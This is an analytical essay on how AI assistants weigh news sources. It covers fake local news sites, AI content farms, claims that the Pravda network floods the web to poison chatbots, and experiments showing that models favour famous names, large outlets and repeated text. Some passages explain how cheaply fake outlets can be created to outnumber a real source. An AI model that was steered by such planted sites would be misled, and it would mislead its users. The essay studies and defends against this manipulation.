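Some "local" sources have no newsroom. Researchers call partisan websites that pose as neutral local news "pink slime", after a cheap filler in processed meat. In *Sad Milestone* (2024), NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news sites, counted 1,265 of them in the United States in June 2024, compared with 1,213 daily newspapers. News reports still quoted that count in 2026. The comparison leaves out weekly newspapers, radio and television stations, and real sites that never had a print edition, so it doesn't support NewsGuard's conclusion that a website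 claiming to cover local news was more likely than not to be fake.

AI has made such sites much easier to produce. By March 2026, NewsGuard (2026) had identified more than 3,000 "AI content farms", which publish large amounts of machine-written and often inaccurate material. The number had doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 a month, according to The Decoder. Not all of these sites pretend to be local.

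WLRN's *The rise and fall of an AI-driven 'local news outlet'* (2026) describes the South Florida Standard, a site whose editor and reporters were invented and had AI-made portraits. The editor, Sofia Delgado, was supposedly a bilingual mother of two from Hialeah. Software rewrote articles from real outlets and published them under the invented names. Reporters at The Florida Trib, a real local newsroom, traced the site to Drew Chapin, whose company helps clients make unwelcome search results harder to find. Chapin said he had set up 17 such sites to build "geographic topical authority", a phrase close to Google's name for the signal it uses to find good local sources.

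Chapin showed a reporter how to make a new site in 15 minutes with a $10 web address. At that rate, someone could spend $400 and ten hours creating forty fake newspapers for the village's district, all reporting that nobody died. An assistant that trusted local outlets and counted how many agreed would believe them over the station.

Chapin's sites drew few visitors, about 44,000 in total or some 2,600 each. He said that search engines could distinguish them from *The New York Times*. A preference for established outlets puts the radio station at a serious disadvantage, but it also keeps out sites like these.

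It isn't always clear whether local news is fake or just bad. Nota, an AI company whose clients include respected newsrooms, launched 11 sites for American counties that lacked local coverage and employed two part-time editors. It closed the sites after Poynter (2026) and Axios Richmond found stories and photographs copied from local reporters. In Canada, Vescera (2026) reported in *Inside a Surrey ‘local news’ site run by AI* that a site called Surrey Speak had published an AI-generated picture of a real murder victim and false news about a politician.

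### How often assistants cite them

Few people visit these sites, but an assistant can pass their contents on to readers who would never have found them. In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) describes asking ChatGPT, before the November 2026 US elections, which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. The answer listed the Democrat Sean McCann first, as the candidate with the most detailed published plan, and cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. The *Beacon* had published 16 stories, all about McCann. It was one of ten sites, in a larger group of 37, that each promoted a single Democrat. Nobody has established who runs the sites.

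ChatGPT cited at least one of the ten sites in 19 answers, about half of those Huo collected, while Google's products did not promote them. The answer about McCann may have been true, but if a website exists only to publish one candidate's plans, that candidate will look better prepared than rivals whose plans nobody has written up.

NewsGuard found the problem in other assistants too. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that in NewsGuard's audit of seven chatbots, 48.2% of 168 answers about elections cited at least one partisan site posing as local news. Only one answer included a warning that a site was partisan. NewsGuard sells labels that would supply this warning, so it has an interest in the result. These sites exist to cover elections, so the rate is probably much lower for questions about floods or strikes.

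Assistants now handle well-known foreign propaganda better. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that in a test NPR ran with NewsGuard, chatbots mostly debunked false stories from China, Iran and Russia and did better than search engines, though AI summaries above search results did worse. Chatbots likely handle the foreign stories better because journalists have already debunked many of them, so a search finds the correction, while hardly anyone had written about the *Kalamazoo Beacon*.

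### Planted stories or missing ones?

By volume, the largest known attempt to influence chatbots is a pro-Russian network called Pravda. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a European language model. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that about 40 of the 150 sites NewsGuard examined had web addresses referring to regions of Ukraine. The sites copied Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and did no original reporting.

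In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. NewsGuard suggested that the network was "grooming" language models by flooding the web so that its claims would end up in training data and search results.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes this. Its researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok in April 2025, repeating them in two countries to get 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Of the 34 answers that cited a Pravda site, 14 came from questions that NewsGuard had used and 20 from questions about very specific claims that appeared only in Pravda stories. None came from the three questions about well-known falsehoods. The researchers conclude that the chatbots had run into "data voids", subjects on which there is little reliable material.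 They also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as false together with answers that repeated it.

The researchers are probably right that the one-third figure exaggerates what ordinary users see, but their own test was small and doesn't really separate the two explanations. Someone planting a story would choose a subject nobody else covers, so Pravda citations would cluster on obscure questions whether the cause was planting or a scarcity of other sources. The researchers acknowledge that people can create data voids deliberately, and Lawfare argues that both causes are at work.

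The British think-tank Demos later tested five models on 50 claims from a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of Russia's Wagner mercenaries. The claims were so strange that no serious outlet would have covered them. One was that Ukraine puts dead soldiers into meat products. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that 52% of the answers rejected the claims in some way, while 16.6% endorsed them or treated them as a legitimate part of a debate. OpenAI replied that Demos had tested a model that had since been retired and was never used in ChatGPT.

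The remedy depends on the cause. More local reporting would fill a void around a real event, such as the attack on the village, but not around an invented one, because reporters don't write in advance that a particular massacre didn't happen. For invented events, companies have to recognise the source. *TildeOpen LLM* describes removing the Pravda sites from the model's training data, which is sensible but doesn't stop an assistant from finding them in a live search. A list of banned sites would also miss any fake district newspaper created after the list was compiled.

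## Can a machine recognise a reliable small outlet?

A list of approved sites has the opposite fault, because it leaves out every honest newspaper that nobody has rated. To avoid both faults, an assistant would have to tell the radio station from a fake district newspaper by what each has published. But the station has put very little online, and probably nobody has checked its accuracy.

### Ten stories or a thousand

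A short track record gives an imprecise estimate of an outlet's error rate, as the earlier comparison of the agency and the station showed. Suppose this time that fact-checkers find errors in 2 of 10 stories from the station and 200 of 1,000 from the agency. Both have an observed error rate of 20%, but the agency's true rate is probably between 18% and 23%, while the station's could be anywhere from 6% to 51%.

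An assistant that ranks outlets by a single number has to deal with this uncertainty somehow. If it scores each outlet by its worst plausible error rate, the station gets 51% and loses to almost everyone. Statisticians more often pull each record toward an average, as if the outlet had published some extra stories with a typical number of errors:

estimated error rate = (errors found + k × average rate) / (stories checked + k)

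Here k is the number of imaginary extra stories. The table uses k = 20 and adds a second station with a perfect record.

| Outlet | Errors found | Estimate if the average rate is 10% | Estimate if the average rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 200 in 1,000 | 20% | 20% |
| Station | 2 in 10 | 13% | 27% |
| Second station | 0 in 10 | 7% | 20% |

The agency's estimate hardly changes with the average. The station, with the same ten stories, ranks above the agency if the average is 10% and below it if the average is 30%. At 30%, the second station only matches an agency that got 200 stories wrong, and it would need 40 stories in a row without an error to bring its estimate down to 10%.

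Pulling an outlet's score toward an average is still sensible, because a very good or very bad score on ten stories is often luck. The hard part is choosing which outlets to average. A group of all websites that call themselves local news would include the fakes and have a high error rate. Licensed radio stations would probably have a lower one.

An average error rate sometimes describes no actual outlet. In the earlier made-up example, 900 honest small outlets were wrong 10% of the time and 100 fakes were wrong 90% of the time, so the average was 18%. It makes more sense to ask which group an outlet belongs to. The odds that it is honest start at 9 to 1. Each correct story multiplies them by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each error divides them by 9, so two correct stories raise them to 729 to 1. A few checks can therefore expose a site that mostly invents its news, but they can't establish whether an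 honest station is right 80% or 95% of the time.

An accuracy check would not catch a site like the South Florida Standard, which had no reporters. Its software rewrote articles from real outlets, so many of its stories could pass.

### Professional ratings

NewsGuard scores sites on nine criteria, including whether they publish false content, correct errors and separate news from opinion. Researchers commonly treat sites that score below 60 out of 100 as unreliable, and *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* uses this cutoff. A station with three employees could report accurately and still lose points for having no corrections page.

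In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared NewsGuard's scores with five other sets of expert ratings. The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They conclude that experts broadly agree on which sites are better, and most of their figures support this. The ratings also don't simply follow fame. NewsGuard gave Fox News 57, just under the usual threshold for trustworthiness, and the *Chicago Tribune* 92.

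Experts can still disagree about one site. On a scale from 0 to 1, professional fact-checkers gave Common Dreams, a left-wing American news site, 0.03, while Media Bias/Fact Check, an American rating site, gave it 0.75. An assistant would reject or accept the site depending on which ratings it relied on.

Agreement between raters is also no evidence about outlets that only one group has rated. The six sets covered 11,520 sites between them, but the fact-checkers had rated 60, Ad Fontes Media 283 and NewsGuard 8,178. On average, each site had about 1.6 ratings. Lin and colleagues predicted the missing ratings from the existing ones, then combined everything into one score. For a site with a single rating, that score is largely one rater's opinion and predictions based on it.

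Coverage has grown since. NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* gives a total of more than 35,000 sources, whose publishers account for over 95% of online engagement with news. Thousands of small outlets could still share the remaining 5%. A station whose audience listens on the radio adds almost nothing to online engagement, so leaving it out barely changes the percentage.

Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* combines many experts' ratings of 24,000 sites in more than 100 countries. That averages fewer than 240 sites per country, and coverage is probably uneven because most raters concentrate on particular topics or places. Ad Fontes, one of the contributors, focuses mainly on the United States. These totals don't show what share of the world's local or non-English outlets has a rating.

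The collection also gives the highest possible score to the websites of 892 universities because they appear in a ranking of the world's top 1,000, according to Science Feedback's technical appendix. This may be reasonable for universities, but it shows how easily prestige can enter a credibility score.

### Ratings by ordinary people

Asking the public would be cheaper. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2019) asked about 2,000 Americans in two surveys how much they trusted 60 news sites. A third were mainstream outlets, and the others were either highly partisan or published outright falsehoods. When the researchers gave Democrats and Republicans equal weight, the public's ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

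According to MIT News' *Want to squelch fake news?*, Democrats gave the mainstream outlets an average trust rating of 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, and Republicans gave them 2.3. Both parties rated the partisan and fake sites lower, between 1.7 and 1.9.

Much of this success came from people distrusting outlets they didn't know. Facebook had planned to count only ratings from readers who were familiar with an outlet, but the public's ratings became much less useful when Pennycook and Rand tried this. Rand told MIT News that the people who know fake news sites are mostly people who like them.

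The same habit would harm the station. Hardly anyone outside its district has heard of it, so a national survey would probably rank it with the fake news sites. Pennycook and Rand's three categories didn't include honest but obscure outlets, so the correlation of 0.90 doesn't show that the public can recognise one. The two researchers suggest showing people samples of an outlet's work before asking them to rate it, which might help the station if the samples were translated. Rand also warned that the results might not hold in countries with a weaker tradition of press freedom.

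People may judge an unknown outlet less harshly once they have read something from it. Peterson and Allamong (2022), in *The Influence of Unknown Media on Public Opinion*, ran two experiments with about 11,000 Americans. They first asked participants which outlets they wanted to read, then randomly showed them an article under a familiar name, the same article under an unfamiliar local or foreign name, or no article.

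Peterson and Allamong found that people were far less willing to choose unfamiliar outlets, but when they did read an article under an unfamiliar name, it changed their opinions about as much as it did under a familiar one. They also found that people viewed the unknown outlets neutrally and didn't trust the familiar ones much, which gave the familiar outlets little advantage.

Most people choosing what to read would avoid an outlet they don't know, but someone who uses an assistant doesn't make that choice. This helps the station, whose count may reach readers who would never have opened its page. It helps the *Kalamazoo Beacon* just as much, so the assistant has to do the filtering that readers used to do themselves.

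### Ratings by language models

Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer tested whether language models could judge an outlet's credibility from memory. They gave a model a site's web address and asked for a credibility score between 0 and 1, or −1 if it didn't know the site. Liao and Cao (2026) report in *Brand-as-Memory* that the models agreed only moderately with human experts, and that whether a model rated an outlet at all depended on the outlet's popularity.

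Declining to rate an unknown station is better than inventing a score, but the developer then has to decide how the software should handle a missing score. If the software treats it as zero, the station is left out of the answer, and if the software fills in an average, the choice of average matters as much as it did in the table.

A later test found closer agreement, but it covered only well-known outlets. Liao and Cao measured how credible a model found eight British and American outlets, and the results correlated at 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. With so few outlets, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.26 to 1. The model also put the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*, the reverse of Media Bias/Fact Check's order. Such ratings may have been in the model's training data. If so, agreement about *The New York Times* would not show that a model can assess a station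 that nobody has rated.

In *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), Loru, Nudo and colleagues compared three models' ratings of news outlets with those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. They also had models look up outside information before rating an outlet. This should work better for small outlets than relying on the models' memory, as long as somebody has written about them.

A model can also judge the article instead of the outlet. In *Evaluation of Reliability Criteria for News Publishers* (2024), a model answered specific questions about news articles. It agreed with human annotators on whether an article opened with facts and whether it attacked someone, and agreed fairly well on bias and sensational language. A report from an unknown station could score well on all of these criteria. So could the agency's story, because "12 people died, the government said" is calm and factual in style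 even if 60 people died.

### The same story under another name

Models can judge the same news content differently when only the source's name changes. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of news articles with the same content but different outlet names, and asked which article met higher journalistic standards. They balanced the order of the articles, so a model that considered only the content should have had no preference between outlets. Several models, particularly the larger ones, strongly preferred certain outlets, and their preferences were similar.

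Khan and colleagues then used real coverage of 3,855 events. For each event, a model chose among three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the labels, the choices shifted noticeably toward whichever articles now carried the favoured names. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect, and sometimes strengthened the preference.

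Fame alone doesn't explain these preferences, which seem to reflect something closer to reputation. The researchers counted how often each outlet's name appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. Fox News appeared often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared less often but ranked high. Relying on reputation is less arbitrary than counting mentions, but it doesn't help an outlet that has no reputation outside its district.

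Giving a model facts about an unknown outlet might not reliably help. Some models favoured sources with more social media followers, while others favoured those with fewer. Models also treated an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave it as a founding year or a number of years.

#### When the name and the evidence conflict

Liao and Cao tested models that read images. They made screenshots of news articles, changed the name at the top, and asked the models whether this was "a credible, trustworthy news source". Each article had two versions with the same facts, one that named its sources and cited public records and one that used anonymous sources and sensational language. The table converts the main model's average scores into rough probabilities of answering "yes" rather than "no".

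| | Well-sourced version | Poorly sourced version |
|---|---|---|
| Respected outlet, such as Reuters or the BBC | 99% | 83% |
| Less respected outlet, such as *The Sun* | 27% | 1% |

A badly sourced article under a respected name did much better than a well-sourced article under a less respected one. Overall, an article's name had about 1.8 times as much influence as the quality of its sourcing. When the researchers asked directly whether an article cited specific sources, the model answered correctly and almost ignored the name. It could therefore recognise good sourcing but gave it less weight than the name.

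This result is less damning than it looks, because the question was about the *source*, and someone asked whether Reuters is trustworthy should consider more than one article. The effect also varied widely across the seven models tested, with ratios from 0.44 to 3.44, and the name mattered more than the sourcing in five of them.

Changing the reporter's name made almost no difference in the main model. If an experienced agency reporter moved to the station, her byline might therefore add little to its credibility with such a model.

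#### Large and small newspapers

None of the eight outlets was local. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, came closer to the village case by inventing both the sources and the facts. They gave 13 models two tables about a made-up person, place or event that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and asked which of the two equally plausible details was correct. They then measured how much adding source names changed the probability of each answer. If a model chose the first date 50% of the time without names and 58% with them, the names raised the probability of that answer by 8 percentage points.

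Most models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. All 13 favoured a newspaper with a circulation of 25,000 to 600,000 over one with 100 to 5,000. To check that the models weren't just favouring bigger numbers, Schuster and colleagues relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, and the preference disappeared. This is the clearest evidence that models penalise small outlets for being small, since these newspapers had no track record.

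Most models slightly preferred a newspaper named after the place in question to one named after somewhere else. Models also favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available", so an assistant already helps the station by recording its name along with its count.

Repetition had a stronger effect than any of this. The models normally favoured a government agency over a social media user, but all 13 switched to the user's answer when the user's table appeared twice under the same username, a shift of about 30 points on average. Showing a separate table for each of two users produced a shift of about 34 points, while listing both users above a single table produced only about 6. The models responded much more to repeated text than to the number of people who agreed.

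In the village case, the government's name, the agency's size and the forty reprints would all push the model towards the figure of 12. Only the station's location would favour 60. Merging the reprints into one entry before the model reads them should remove much of the effect of repetition.

The correct response to these invented conflicts was that nobody could tell. Most models rarely chose "Can't be answered" when the researchers offered it. However, the test didn't let models reason before answering, and current assistants usually do better when they can reason.

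#### Foreign sources

There is less evidence on foreign sources. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models assess 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics, varying the stated author. The models agreed closely with one another when they saw no author. When told the author was Chinese, all four agreed less with the statements, and the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner showed the largest drop. The stated authors were individuals, not news outlets, so this only suggests that models might also agree less with a foreign newspaper.

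#### Can an instruction fix it?

Instructing models how to judge sources has had mixed results. In Liao and Cao's test, one sentence telling the model to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet cut the outlet's effect by 89%. A similar instruction failed in Khan and colleagues' test. Schuster and colleagues told models to consider credibility and disregard simple repetition, which weakened the repetition effect but in most cases didn't restore the models' original preferences.

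The difference may come from what other information the models had. Liao and Cao's articles were either clearly well sourced or clearly badly sourced, so a model that ignored the name could still choose based on the sourcing. Khan and colleagues' articles had no such planned difference in quality. The village case is closer to Khan and colleagues' study, because neither report explains how the dead were counted, and an assistant told to ignore the names would have little left to compare.

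Training can do more than instructions. Schuster and colleagues retrained one small model to answer the same way whether or not a table appeared twice. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this reduced the repetition effect by up to 79% and kept at least 72% of the model's original preference between sources. The retraining makes a model more consistent, but its original preference could still be a bad one.

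The models in these experiments were mostly small, and all are older than those behind today's assistants. Newer models may weigh evidence better, but greater ability might not be enough, since Khan and colleagues found stronger preferences in larger models, as did Liao and Cao.

### What would help

AI companies could keep separate records of an outlet's accuracy for each place and topic. Models already make such distinctions among scientific journals. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the models chose *The New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical papers but 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. The effect was weaker for news outlets, perhaps because most of them cover a wide range of topics.

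Splitting the records makes the samples even smaller, so the company would still have to pull its estimates toward an average, but it could use the outlet's own average. Suppose the station has 5 errors in 100 checked stories, including 1 error in 4 stories about attacks. With k = 20 and the station's own average of 5%, its estimated error rate on attacks is (1 + 1)/24, or about 8%. With an average of 30% for all small websites, the estimate would be about 29%.

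In the earlier example, the agency was right 90% of the time overall but in only 26 of 50 reports from remote provinces. The same method would estimate its error rate in those provinces at (24 + 2)/70, or 37%. An assistant that knew this would rely on the agency less for news from the village, but just as much for national politics.

Companies could also credit an outlet for reporting a detail first, but only if later evidence confirms it. The station would gain credit if an inquiry found that about 60 people died, because it published that number before anyone else. It would lose credit if the inquiry found that 12 died, so guessing quickly would not be rewarded. Sites that rewrite other people's articles can pass an accuracy check, but they would gain nothing here because they always publish later.

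Google already looks at whether other publishers cite the outlet that broke a story, but this only works if those publishers are willing to give credit. Publication times could show who reported first without relying on credit, although websites can fake them. A company could instead use the time its own crawler first saw each page, but if the crawler visited a news agency every minute and a local station once a day, the station would look late. The company would have to visit small local sites more often, at least when something has happened nearby.

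Finally, companies could disclose how their assistants choose sources. A company could run the name-swapping experiments on its own assistant, with small stations and regional-language newspapers among the names, and publish the results. It could also publish the score its software gives to an outlet it knows nothing about. Asking the assistant itself isn't enough. When Schuster and colleagues asked the models directly which source in each pair was more credible, the answers in 38 of 195 comparisons significantly contradicted what the models did when the same kinds of source disagreed.
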